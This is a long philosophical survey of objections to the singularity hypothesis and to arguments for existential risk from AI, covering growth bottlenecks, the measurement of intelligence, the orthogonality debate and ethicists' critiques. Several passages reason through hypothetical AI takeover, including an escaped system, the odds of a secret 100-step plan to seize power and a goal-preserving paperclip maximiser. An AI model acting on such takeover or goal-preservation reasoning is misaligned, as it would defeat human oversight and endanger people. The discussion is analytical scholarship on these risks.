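Thorstad and Walsh ask how fast machines could improve. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead ask how fast those improvements could change the world. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they consider "normal" technologies even though both transformed society. They distinguish between inventing new methods, building useful products, and getting people to adopt them. New methods can develop very quickly while adoption takes decades.

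When electric motors replaced steam engines, factory owners gained little until they rebuilt their factories around the new machines, which took about a generation. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a program that American hospitals used to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. Hospitals have good reason to test such programs for a long time, and a more intelligent program would not by itself speed up a trial or a change in the law.

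This makes a sudden break in history less likely even if AI research speeds up greatly. The argument applies less to the AI companies themselves, which are eager to use their own products and face few of a hospital's obstacles. A feedback loop could run there while other organizations were still deciding whether to adopt the previous version. Some dangers also do not depend on general adoption. A criminal can use a program that no hospital would trust, and a system that had escaped control could do harm without being widely used. The essay is therefore more persuasive about jobs, medicine and economic growth than about the risks that worry Bostrom most.

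### Frozen brains and windfall profits

Doubts about growth also affect what people should do now. Thorstad first considers people who hope a singularity will let them live on as uploaded minds. Companies already offer to freeze brains or preserve them for later scanning, and some optimists might consider this before they would otherwise die. The procedures are expensive and kill anyone who undergoes them alive. They also help only if the preserved brain lasts until somebody can use it.

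If a company has a 1 percent chance of failing each year, it has about a 74 percent chance of lasting 30 years but only a 13 percent chance of lasting 200. Someone who expects a singularity within decades can therefore justify preservation much more easily than someone who expects slow progress. This seems right, and it is a strong reason not to give up years of healthy life for the chance. For someone about to die anyway, the main cost is money, so even a small chance might be worth buying.

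A second consequence concerns *windfall clauses*, in which an AI company promises to share any profits above some enormous level. Economic models suggest that an intelligence explosion could bring runaway growth, with most of the gains going to a few companies, while competition from machines could push wages below what people need to live on. Thorstad thinks such clauses are among the most important policies there are if a singularity is likely, and worthwhile but less urgent if it is unlikely.

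He may understate the case for acting early. Companies should be most willing to promise to share windfall profits while they think such profits are unlikely, because the promise costs them almost nothing if the profits never arrive. Once a windfall looks probable, the promise becomes very expensive. Machines that only matched human workers could also concentrate wealth, even without an intelligence explosion.

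### Existential risk without a singularity

The objection matters most for the argument that superintelligence could destroy humanity. Bostrom relies on fast growth to explain how one project could get far ahead of its rivals, and how a machine could become powerful enough to overcome all human resistance. Thorstad concludes that people who doubt the growth should worry less about existential risk, to the extent that their worry rests on this argument. Newer arguments, such as one the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published in 2021, don't depend on a singularity. Thorstad approves of the attempt but thinks that such arguments must overcome three difficulties.

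The first is *dominance*. If powerful systems emerge slowly, several projects will probably have them at about the same time, and people will have longer to notice problems and respond. Defenders then need to explain how one machine could still take control. They might answer that many systems could together displace people, but that is a different claim and needs its own evidence.

The second is *power*. Carlsmith's machines have ordinary advantages such as money, influence, skill at hacking and access to weapons. Thorstad accepts that these could cause disasters, but the claim that they could cause extinction or permanent loss of control is much stronger. He notes that even the deliberate use of every existing nuclear weapon would probably not cause an existential catastrophe. It is reasonable to ask for more support for the stronger claim, though a capable machine with bad goals might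 look for survivors and adapt to their defences, which would not happen in a nuclear war.

Davidson and his co-author try to overcome these difficulties by defending a weaker claim. In *rebooting the singularity* they distinguish weak and strong versions of the singularity hypothesis, and claim that the weak version is much easier to defend and almost as worrying for safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the abstract of an academic talk, takes a similar position. It calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change what AI systems can do in ways that matter for safety. This would be compatible with the tenfold speed limit in Thorstad's own example of a bottleneck. A decade of progress in one year could leave regulators and safety researchers far behind even if no machine became godlike, though that would not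 show that a catastrophe was likely.

The third hurdle is *urgency*. If the danger is far away, safety work done today may be useless by then, just as methods designed for the rule-based programs of the 1980s might be of little use for neural networks. Later generations will also know more and have more money, and may have fewer urgent problems, such as extreme poverty, to spend it on. These are good reasons to postpone work on a distant threat. But Thorstad's argument is about how fast intelligence would grow once machines could improve themselves. He says very little about when they will reach that point, and slow growth that began in five years could become dangerous sooner than an explosion that began in fifty.

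## The objection that the singularity misunderstands intelligence

Thorstad assumed for the sake of argument that machines can have general intelligence, and asked how fast it would grow. Other critics reject the assumption. Some deny that intelligence is a single quantity that could explode. Some believe machines lack something intelligence requires, such as understanding or a body. Others argue that the word "intelligence" changes meaning partway through the case for existential risk. Defenders have to answer these claims separately, because any one of them could be true even if the others were false.

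### Whether intelligence is one quantity

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present his argument in New York and attacked it in a blog post. He complained that Chalmers never defined AI, AI+ and AI++. Telling a human-level machine from a superhuman one requires measuring intelligence, and nobody knows how to do that for minds in general. When people raised this problem, Chalmers spoke instead of a quantity G and the capacities linked to it, which Pigliucci thought just as vague. Like Walsh, Pigliucci insisted that computing power is not intelligence.

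The published article is more careful than the talk Pigliucci describes. It defines all three levels, states what G must do, and does not rely on trends in computing power. But it also gives no way to measure G, so this part of the complaint still applies.

A piece in The New Atlantis argues that it is meaningless to ask whether a dog, a crow or a chimpanzee is the most intelligent. Crows can use tools in ways that dogs cannot, but each species has the abilities that suit its own way of life. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* extends the point to AI, which will probably be superhuman in some areas and worse than people in others. Even within one area, it may combine great insight with mistakes that hardly any person would make. On this view, general intelligence is the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and any single-number measure of it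 is arbitrary.

Hutter starts from almost the same definition and does turn it into a number. With the AI researcher Shane Legg, he scores an agent π by the formula

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the agent's expected performance there, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. An environment with a ten-bit program therefore gets a weight of about one thousandth, and one with a twenty-bit program about one millionth. Scores lie between 0 and 1. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score, though no real computer could run it.

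But the length of a program depends on the programming language. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter himself showed that, with a suitable choice of language, any agent a computer can run comes close to the maximum score. A sensible choice would avoid the silliest rankings, but the measure would then depend partly on human judgement about which languages are sensible.

Hutter's scale also has a maximum, so intelligence measured on it cannot explode. He imagines a series of chess programs whose intelligence I rises steadily from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect play. Measured by 1/(1 − I) instead, a program at 0.99 scores 100, a program at 0.999 scores 1,000, and the score approaches infinity as play approaches perfection, even though the programs play the same games as before. Hutter finds the original scale more natural for chess but thinks intelligence in the much richer real world may have no maximum.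 He doubts that people are already close to the maximum, though he cannot rule it out.

This objection counts more against the argument for an intelligence explosion than against the possibility of superhuman machines. A machine that is better than every human at each of a hundred tasks comes out ahead however one weights the tasks. Bostrom defines superintelligence in roughly this way, as greatly exceeding human performance in virtually all domains of interest, so he does not need a single scale. The lack of one matters when humans and machines are each better at some tasks, or when somebody claims that one machine is 10 percent more intelligent than another. The proportionality thesis depends on claims like that. The objection also suggests that there may be no clear moment at which AI+ arrives, because a machine could transform one field while remaining very poor at another.

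In the symposium, Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence people devise will be so centred on humans that it distorts what it measures. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so an explosion in intelligence by that measure would still matter enormously. This seems right, but differences in scores must also correspond to differences in the amount of intelligence, and on familiar measures they often do not. Hanson had pointed out that average IQ scores were rising by three points a decade, and Chalmers answered that 90 points in 300 years would produce AI+ at best. However, an IQ score mainly gives a person's rank. A score of 190 means that about one person in a billion would do as well, but it does not measure how much more that person can do than others.

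In *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, Prinz objected that if Chalmers's reasoning were right, a singularity would already exist. According to Chalmers, this relies on Bostrom's argument about simulated worlds. Superintelligent beings could run so many simulations that simulated people would greatly outnumber unsimulated people, so if a singularity is likely, we are probably simulated. Our creators would then probably destroy us before we could build AI++ and threaten them. According to Awret's summary, Prinz thinks humanity is doomed whether or not we are simulated, but that this is nothing to worry about.

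Chalmers has some sympathy with Prinz's argument about simulations, but he expects most simulations to run unobserved. Their creators might leave millions of them running overnight and collect the statistics in the morning, so they would have little to fear from the people inside. He accepts that ordinary disasters, which Prinz also mentions, could prevent a singularity, since he already counts them as defeaters. The strangeness of Prinz's conclusion does not show which premise is false. Prinz also assumes that intelligence comes in higher and lower levels, so his argument does not support critics who deny this.

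### What machines might lack

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began criticizing AI in the 1960s, when most programs consisted of facts and explicit rules. He argued that skilled people seldom work this way. An experienced driver slows down for a child near the road without looking up a rule about children, and this know-how comes from having a body and growing up among other people. A program with a million facts would need a way to select the ones that mattered in a new situation, and a further rule for selecting them would raise the same problem.

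In 2012 Dreyfus applied the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's warning about the *first step fallacy* to the singularity. The fallacy is to assume that a limited early success puts the final goal within reach. Someone who climbs a hill gets closer to the sky but cannot reach it by climbing further. In The New York Review of Books, a review of Dreyfus's early work noted that he listed numerous cases in which small successes made AI researchers overconfident. He concluded that there was no reason to think AI had made any progress towards human-level intelligence, or that such intelligence was possible for a machine.

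The warning is sound, and it applies to anyone who infers a singularity from a series of impressive demonstrations. But it does not show that any particular method will fail, and Chalmers's argument from brain emulation does not depend on how well AI research has gone. Dreyfus's claim about progress has become very hard to defend. By 2026, AI systems could discuss almost any subject, write working software and solve difficult mathematical problems, and they often picked out the relevant facts without a rule for doing so.

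Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart describe two schools of AI, one that tried to build minds from logic and symbols and one that used statistics and took the brain as its model. Present language models are neural networks and descend from the second school, whereas Hubert Dreyfus mostly attacked the first. Their success partly supports his view that explicit rules were the wrong approach, but it counts against his pessimism about machines. Chalmers had already noted that Dreyfus's objections to rule-based symbolic systems left room for networks of this sort.

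One of Dreyfus's more specific claims was easier to test. According to the computer scientist Seymour Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Dreyfus argued that a mechanical arm controlled by a digital computer could not move fast enough to play ping-pong. Papert was a hostile critic and mockingly called this the best of Dreyfus's difficulties. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported that its table tennis robot had won 13 of 29 matches against people, though it lost every match against the advanced players. Bodily skill has been harder for machines than conversation, as Dreyfus might have expected, but not impossible.

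Several contributors to the symposium named other things they considered missing. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield emphasized understanding, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen emphasized the body and its surroundings, and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn emphasized culture. Chalmers replied that one could replace "intelligence" with "understanding" throughout his argument. If people can emulate a brain that understands, and then improve on it, later systems may understand still more. He added that engineers could account for bodies and culture by giving an AI a robotic body and the company of other intelligent systems, or by simulating its surroundings as well as its brain.

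These replies succeed in defending the possibility of a singularity, but the last one conflicts with Chalmers's advice to keep early systems in a sealed virtual world. Awret reports that Heylighen expected such confinement to make an AI much less capable. If Heylighen is right, people could study the sealed systems safely but would learn little from them about the more capable ones outside.

The logician Selmer Bringsjord tried to show that an intelligence explosion is mathematically impossible. No ordinary computer can turn itself into a machine of a higher computational class, one able to solve problems that no ordinary computer can solve, and he placed human minds in that higher class. Chalmers answered that a machine can become more intelligent without changing class. If human minds are ordinary computers, then mice and Einstein are in the same class, and nothing suggests that Einstein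 was near the top of it. If human minds do belong to a higher class, then engineers could use the same processes, as Chalmers had also answered Penrose. The reply succeeds because Bringsjord's classes have very little to do with what people usually mean by intelligence.

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith offer a more developed argument in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They regard the brain as a complex system whose parts and patterns of behaviour keep changing with its history and surroundings. Running such a system on a computer would require a mathematical model of it, and they argue that no adequate model is possible. One of their main examples is conversation, in which a speaker can change the subject, make a joke or give a word a new sense at any moment, so no sample of past conversations represents all future ones.

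Chalmers cannot avoid this argument by defining intelligence through behaviour, because Landgrebe and Smith deny that machines will produce the behaviour. The argument's weak point is that it requires a model to predict what the modelled system will do. Nobody can predict whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next year, but a computer can simulate a year of realistic Paris weather. Similarly, an emulation might behave like a typical person without predicting what any actual person will do. A machine could also learn to do a job without containing a model of the brain.

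*There Is No General AI*, a 2019 paper, argued that it was mathematically impossible to program a machine that mastered human dialogue. The evidence about conversation has since gone against this argument. GPT-4.5's success in five-minute conversations does not amount to mastery, but the argument gave no reason to expect that machines would get even that far. It now needs a much more exact account of where their progress will stop.

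Searle's objection is different, since he could accept any of these results. He distinguishes features that exist whatever anybody thinks, such as mass and digestion, from *observer-relative* ones. A banknote, for example, is money only because people treat it as money. In *What Your Computer Can't Know* (2014), a review of books by Bostrom and Floridi, he argues that computation in a machine is also observer-relative. A calculator's electrical states really do change, but those changes count as addition only because people interpret them that way. He concludes that computers have no beliefs or desires of their own, so it is unrealistic to fear that they will decide to destroy us.

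Chalmers's behavioural definition avoids this objection. In an endnote quoted in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021), Bostrom says that he thinks Searle is wrong but that the matter seems irrelevant to his book. A machine's physical effects do not depend on how anyone describes it. A guided missile turns when its target turns, whether or not it wants to reach the target. Searle himself allowed that people could program robots to kill everyone they met.

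In their 2025 book on superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win depends on how you define the word. An essay in the online magazine The Hinternet replies that whether a machine really wants anything matters for predicting what it will do. This could be true if real wants make behaviour more persistent. A system that only imitates people with goals might drop a plan when the conversation moves on, whereas one with its own goals might return to it for years. But people could look for that difference in behaviour without first settling what wanting is.

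### Two meanings of intelligence

Müller and Cannon accept both that machines may become superintelligent and escape human control, and that the orthogonality thesis is true. But they argue that the two claims do not combine into an argument for existential risk, because each is true of a different kind of intelligence. *General intelligence* is the broad human kind, which includes the ability to think about what goals to have. *Instrumental intelligence* is skill in achieving a given goal. A machine would need general intelligence to escape human control, but the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence. A machine that can think about its goals at least as well as people can might give up the harmful ones.

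Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. The program AlphaZero, which plays superhuman chess and Go, is like the soldier, and it is harmless because it considers nothing beyond the board. To become a threat, such a program would have to recognize that it also depends on electricity and that people can switch it off. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a program that could consider all this would not also ask whether winning is worth so much. They imagine a greatly improved Go program that can consider killing everyone to improve its chances but supposedly cannot consider that some things matter more than winning at Go, and they find this limit arbitrary.

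Müller and Cannon also consider two ways a defender could respond. The defender could claim that no goal is better than any other, so a machine that reflected on its goal could not discover a better one. Or the defender could claim that a machine might realize its goal is wrong and still have no motive to change it. Müller and Cannon reply that defenders have not argued for the first claim, and that if they made the second, they would no longer need the orthogonality thesis.

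Häggström (2021) gives the best reply in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, arguing that instrumental intelligence is enough for the whole argument. He agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal, but argues that it would judge any new goal by the one it already has. A machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible would consider how many paperclips a new goal would bring, so it would usually keep the old one, as the theorem-proving machine would. It would change its goal if, for example, a more powerful machine offered it 10¹⁷ paperclips to do so and threatened to smash it otherwise, but only for the sake of the paperclips.

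Häggström also traces the supposedly arbitrary line to the difference between being able to consider a thought and being able to conclude that it is true. An intelligent machine can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and its intelligence helps it to reject the idea. It can also consider whether killing all humans has negative utility. If "utility" means games of Go won, that claim is false, so a more intelligent machine is less likely to believe it.

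The example of the general supports Häggström more than it supports Müller and Cannon. A general who gives up a battle has changed a plan but still wants to win the war. Broad, flexible thinking about means is therefore compatible with a fixed final goal, and such thinking would be enough to make a machine dangerous. Müller and Cannon point out that people sometimes change even their deepest goals. Häggström suggests that this happens because people are unclear about their final goals, if they have any. But machines that learn from human writing might be just as unclear about theirs. His reply shows that a brilliant planner with a fixed and terrible goal is possible, but not that real systems will be like that.

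He concedes that his reply is circular in one respect, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible, which would be false if the objection from moral realism were correct. He doubts that objection but does not rule it out. He also describes an intermediate possibility, suggested by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, in which a machine's goals drift until they settle at one of a limited number of resting points. Designers could not then choose its final goals freely, but they could try to start it near a good resting point.

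Chalmers warned that even a perfectly moral machine might replace people. Häggström recalls Bostrom's example of a machine that discovers that pleasure is the only good. It might rearrange all matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains would be an inefficient use of that matter. Müller and Cannon do not think their objection makes AI safe either, since they accept that highly capable instrumental systems could cause enormous damage if people designed or used them badly.

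### Agency without intelligence

The philosopher Luciano Floridi thinks both sides misunderstand what AI is. In his 2016 essay *Should We Be Afraid of AI?* he calls believers in the singularity "Singularitarians" and disbelievers "AItheists", and compares both to religious factions. He considers truly intelligent machines logically possible but utterly implausible, because nobody has any idea how to build one. The AItheists, a label that fits Searle, argue that computers only manipulate symbols, which is not thinking, so there is nothing to discuss. Floridi agrees that computers do not think, but he believes the AItheists overlook the importance of what computers do.

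Floridi argues that AI separates *agency*, the ability to act successfully in pursuit of a goal, from intelligence. A dishwasher cleans plates well without knowing what a plate is. Its simple movements are enough because people built a box around it and arrange the plates inside. Floridi calls this *enveloping*, and he thinks people are doing the same to much of the world. Warehouses have floor markings for robots, and forms have fixed fields that software can read. Machines look more intelligent partly because people have simplified their surroundings.

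Because Floridi thinks machines lack understanding, he holds that they cannot be guilty of anything and that responsibility belongs to the people who design, sell and deploy them and adapt their institutions to them. If a hospital's software wrongly sends patients home, the useful questions are who tested it, who chose it and who could overrule it. Floridi and his colleagues proposed five principles for the people responsible. Four come from medical ethics: do good, avoid harm, respect people's autonomy and be just. The fifth, explicability, requires that people can find out how a system works and who is answerable for it.

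This is a sensible way to assign responsibility for existing systems, even if Floridi is wrong about intelligence. His dismissal of the singularity is less well supported. Because he separates success from intelligence, he cannot infer from a machine's lack of intelligence that it will fail at a task. His argument also requires that machines remain dependent on environments people have prepared for them. That may be true of kitchens and city streets for a long time. But AI research already takes place largely in an envelope, because programs can write code, run it and compare the scores inside a computer.

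### What a system could do without understanding

Nature gives some reason to think that neither good design nor great harm requires understanding. Evolution produced eyes and brains without understanding anything, and smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. A program can likewise propose thousands of changes to another program, test them and keep the best. If this produces better AI, which then proposes better changes, Good's feedback loop can run even if nothing in it understands what it is doing. The loop could still stop for the reasons Thorstad gives, but those reasons don't depend on whether AI understands anything.

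Planning against human opposition is a harder case, because people would respond in ways that nobody had prepared the machine for. A machine that lacks understanding might be unreliable here, doing some things brilliantly and blundering at others, as critics of a single scale of intelligence predict. Suppose a secret plan to take power has 100 steps, and any failure exposes it. A system that succeeds at each step 99 percent of the time completes the plan in about 37 percent of attempts. At 90 percent a step, it succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts. Failure matters much less in research, because a failed experiment usually wastes only time and the program can try again.

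Uneven abilities are therefore a better reason to doubt an early takeover by a single machine than to doubt that AI could speed up its own improvement. They may not protect us for long, because improved systems could also become more reliable. If each step succeeded 99.9 percent of the time, the same plan would succeed about nine times in ten. If such a plan did succeed, Floridi would still be right that the designers were responsible, but nobody could hold them to account, so they would have to apply his principles before the system was switched on.

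## The objection that speculation misdirects ethics

Someone can think a singularity is quite possible and still believe that ethicists should work on something else. The best-known argument for this view comes from a debate about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. In the early 2000s, enthusiasts expected nanotechnology to stop ageing and connect brains to machines, and philosophers were already discussing who would have a right to the results.

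### "If and then"

Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, objects to how such discussions begin. A writer first supposes that a technology might exist one day. If people could stop ageing, for example, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was as bad as murder. Nordmann finds nothing wrong with that statement. But the writer then drops the "if", assumes the treatment is on its way, and concludes that anyone who doubts the research is already helping to kill people. Nordmann calls this *foreshortening the conditional* and complains that it lets an imagined future push aside the present.

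"If A, then B" can be true however improbable A is, so anyone who uses it to argue for preparing for B must also show that A is likely enough to matter. Nordmann thinks people often present steeply rising graphs, including Kurzweil's, instead of showing this. One of his examples comes from the minutes of a workshop on connecting brains to computers. In 2002 paralysed patients could send a computer 2 bits a minute by concentrating, and four years later they could send 40, or about five letters. According to the minutes, at a similar rate of progress they might communicate about as fast as natural speech by 2020. Nordmann answered that no such trend existed, because controlling a device by concentrating is not an early stage of transmitting thoughts.

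The forecast turned out better than Nordmann expected. Nobody reached the speed of speech by 2020, but in 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues described a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly because of illness and who produced 62 words a minute through electrodes in her brain, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. Nordmann was right about the mechanism, since the system decoded her attempts to speak, not her thoughts. His demand that people say exactly what a trend measures was therefore sound, but ethicists who discussed brain implants and privacy in 2007 were not wasting their time.

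He also argues that ethical concern is scarce, so philosophers who devote it to incredible futures have less for technologies that already change people's lives. His example is deep brain stimulation, in which doctors use electrodes to treat tremors or severe depression and can alter a patient's mood at the flick of a switch. He further argues that people cannot really imagine being something other than what they are, so they have no basis for judging whether enhanced beings would be better. This argument counts against some transhumanist hopes but hardly at all against fears of extinction, because people can see why everyone dying would be bad without imagining being superintelligent.

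Nordmann also denies that radical enhancement would continue what people have always done with tools. Eyeglasses and railways help limited bodies get more done, he argues, but do not remove those limits. On Clark and Chalmers's account, though, Otto's notebook becomes part of his memory, so the line between adapting the world and changing the person is less clear than Nordmann's argument requires.

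Nordmann's example of a reasonable worry is global warming. People first looked for evidence that the trend was real and then for ways to slow it, and nobody started by devising an ethics for life under water. He adds that ethicists can decide whether a forecast is worth examining by checking whether it is used to justify research that already has funding, without judging how realistic the forecast is. General AI hardly passed this test in 2007, but it does now, because companies openly say they are trying to build it and spend enormous sums on it. Nordmann would still want ethicists to ask why anyone should accept this programme and its promises before asking what life would be like if it succeeded.

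### Why ethicists might study unlikely futures

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that critics are wrong to object to speculation itself. If ethicists waited until a technology was nearly certain, scientists would have no guidance while they were still choosing what to build. She thinks ethicists should concentrate on what is most valuable, even if it is not the most current or likely. A severe enough outcome can deserve preparation even if it will probably never happen, which is why hospitals plan for fires. People also have to give a remote possibility some attention to decide how much it deserves, as Nordmann himself does when he discusses immortality and mind-reading machines for several pages in order to set them aside.

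Bostrom and Nordmann also disagree about who has the burden of proof. In 2006 Bostrom wrote that anyone who pictures 2050 without human-level AI is making a big assumption that could well be false, so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann accuses him of treating uncertainty as if it meant equal chances, and compares this with creationists' demand for equal standing because biologists cannot offer absolute proof. But Bostrom's advice, which no longer looked eccentric by 2026, was only to consider the possibility, and that does not require equal chances.

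Roache is right that probability alone cannot set priorities. But her approach still needs estimates of probability, and she acknowledges that whether people want an outcome partly affects how likely they think it is. If writers can also make the stakes as high as they like, an imagined catastrophe will outweigh any real harm. It is sensible to discuss remote possibilities while saying how remote they seem and why. Chalmers comes close to doing this. He states his conclusion subject to defeaters, and he does not assume it when he recommends that a hundred people study the subject.

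How much speculation is acceptable also depends on its purpose. In *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, Hansson allows far-fetched examples in basic moral theory, provided that the principle being tested is meant to hold in extreme circumstances. He finds them harder to justify in applied ethics, where they can do harm by distracting from urgent problems. Nordmann makes a similar exception for philosophers, who can learn from Descartes's deceiving demon without believing in it. The philosopher of technology Armin Grunwald later suggested treating such work as exploratory philosophy and keeping it separate from applied ethics. Chalmers's questions about intelligence and personal identity count as exploratory philosophy, but proposals to spend public money or halt a line of research go further, and their supporters owe the public some estimate of the danger.

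### The singularity as religion and myth

Other critics study the people who talk about the singularity, much as an anthropologist studies a community's beliefs. The scholar of religion Robert Geraci compared the writings of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with Jewish and Christian apocalyptic texts such as the Book of Revelation. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, list four features of the pattern he found:

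1. The world divides into two opposed parts, such as mind and body, or software and hardware.
2. The authors feel alienated from the present world, because brains learn slowly and bodies die.
3. A glorious new world of computing minds will replace it.
4. People will enter that world by uploading themselves, as the faithful enter heaven in new bodies.

Even the order of events is similar. In Revelation, Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before God creates a new Jerusalem, while in Moravec's and Kurzweil's story, technology produces a paradise on Earth before machines replace biological life.

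The comparison fits these two authors well but others badly. Good's argument does not mention uploading or immortality, and Bostrom expects catastrophe by default. Syed Mustafa Ali, another contributor to the symposium, objected that Geraci had left out the history and politics of race and colonialism. Geraci and Robinson accept this as an important criticism. An account of people's hopes is incomplete if it does not ask whose hopes they are and who is harmed by their pursuit.

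The French computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia called the singularity a myth in a 2017 book. He compares it with Gnosticism, an ancient religious movement that believed a lesser god had botched the material world and that secret knowledge would free the spirit from it. He also thinks believers in the singularity confuse what they can imagine with what is probable. In his view, technology companies behave like firefighters who commit arson, because they warn the public about a danger they are creating and then offer to protect people from it.

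Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, is one of 40 experts on a panel that advises the United Nations on AI. His book *AI Ethics* (2020) connects fears of superintelligence with older stories, including Frankenstein's monster. In a 2026 interview with elDiarioAR, *El filósofo que asesora a la ONU sobre la IA*, he accepts that some systems fail to respect the limits people set for them. But he considers the story in which AI one day takes control a problem in itself, perhaps a bigger one than the software's present technical limits. He argues that industry leaders present AI's path as one nobody can alter as a marketing strategy, to draw attention to how powerful their products are. He also warns that the vast majority of people will lose out unless somebody acts now.

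Tasioulas (2025), in *To the shoemakers and the ship-builders*, uses history to support the point about destiny. People could have developed steam and nuclear power differently, and the results depended on their values and on who held power. Coeckelbergh's charge is fair against an executive who says that AI may kill everyone and that nothing can stop it, but much less fair against people who fear extinction and want to prevent it. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) that the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development was based on the assumption that people could still choose. They also doubt that frightening the public is good marketing, because it invites regulation.

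### Whether the origin of a belief matters

*Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public debates risk, quotes critics who say that claims about extinction by AI "sound closer to a religion than research". That resemblance does not show that the claims are false. In 1931 the Belgian priest Georges Lemaître proposed that the universe had a beginning, and the astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the idea partly because it sounded like the biblical creation. Later measurements of radiation left over from the early universe supported Lemaître's proposal.

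Motives do affect how much we should rely on someone's word. If Kurzweil badly wants to live forever, his confidence that science will soon make it possible is poor evidence that it will. Sceptics often suspect that forecasters place the arrival of AI just within their own lifetimes. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested this in 2012 on 95 dated predictions and found no such pattern. But more than a third of the forecasters put AI about 15 to 25 years after they were writing, and the experts' predictions were much like everyone else's. These findings are a good reason to give little weight to confident dates, but they do not affect Chalmers's premises, which a reader can examine without trusting Chalmers.

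### The ideologies behind general AI

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres make a more political criticism. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* asks how artificial general intelligence, a system able to do almost any intellectual task, became a dominant goal of AI research. Gebru and Torres find the answer in seven movements, whose initials form the acronym TESCREAL:

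- *Transhumanism*.
- *Extropianism*, an early and very optimistic form of transhumanism.
- *Singularitarianism*, the expectation of a singularity.
- *Cosmism*, which looks forward to spreading intelligence through space.
- *Rationalism*, here meaning an online community that formed around Yudkowsky's essays on clear thinking.
- *Effective altruism*, which looks for the most effective ways to do good.
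- *Longtermism*, which gives great moral weight to people who may live in the distant future.

They argue that the values behind this goal descend from eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children. They think eugenicists' attitudes to race, class and disability are still common in the movement to build general AI. In their view, the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while companies use talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid answering for the harm.

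One of the historical links is well documented. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, soon afterwards became president of the British Eugenics Society. But this does not show what transhumanists believe now. Most of them defend morphological freedom, which would forbid the forced sterilisation that eugenic laws imposed. A more useful question is whether people who rank minds by intelligence undervalue those they rank low, since one can check that against what members of these movements say and build today. The claim about harmful systems needs a separate argument, because a company can build a biased product through haste or poor data, whatever its founders think about the distant future.

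Many people reject the grouping itself. In 2023 the transhumanist James Hughes and his co-author Eli Sennesh compared it to a conspiracy theory. Even some severe critics of these movements describe deep divisions within them. Thomas (2024), in *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, distinguishes a libertarian wing, which stresses each person's right to upgrade, from a progressive wing, which cares more about effects on society. He also notes that Kurzweil does not call himself a transhumanist. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, dismisses much singularity talk as a fantasy of omnipotence but grants that effective altruists and researchers on existential risk do not all think alike. Globaia, in its summary of the TESCREAL paper, also cautions that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the views the paper describes, and that many people who work on AI do not know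 how close they are to these ideologies.

The acronym groups Yudkowsky, who wants to stop companies from building superintelligence, with executives who are trying to build it. Gebru and Torres can answer that both sides treat general AI as the most important event in history, and so make it seem more inevitable than it is. This reply has some merit, but knowing that someone belongs to the group doesn't tell us which policy they support, which is often what matters for ethics.

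### The questions these critics put first

Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which they can develop safety procedures. An engineer can use a large sample of X-rays to test a program that reads them, but nobody can assemble a representative sample of everything a general system might have to do. Their advice does not depend on the history of eugenics, and people who fear a singularity have their own reasons to welcome it.

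Gebru also thinks that imagining a sentient machine helps to hide the workers behind AI. TIME reports that she and her colleagues study the industry's reliance on poorly paid people with insecure jobs, many in the Global South. Workers in Kenya, for instance, earned less than two dollars an hour labelling violent and abusive text for an OpenAI contractor. Gebru's best-known research concerns bias. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed people's gender from photographs. The programs misclassified at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women.

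The science journalist John Horgan, who debated Kurzweil at the 2008 Singularity Summit, adds the environment, jobs, surveillance and war. In *The Singularity Cult*, Horgan (2025) admits that he treated the idea as a joke until some of the world's richest men took it up. He objects to Altman's remark that climate change will not be especially hard to address once people have a really powerful superintelligence. The data centres needed to build one already consume a great deal of energy and water, so Altman is accepting definite environmental harm for a benefit that may never come. His remark is an optimistic version of Nordmann's foreshortened conditional.

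The remaining question is who gets to define the future. Thomas complains that transhumanists discuss enhancement in the abstract, although companies will develop it under existing capitalism. Grba objects to plans for giving AI "human values", because people's interests conflict and a simple set of rules would hide the conflicts. Chalmers asked what the first AI+ should value, but these critics would first ask who has the authority to decide. That question becomes more important if Chalmers is right about how much depends on what the AI+ values.

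### Testing the claim of distraction

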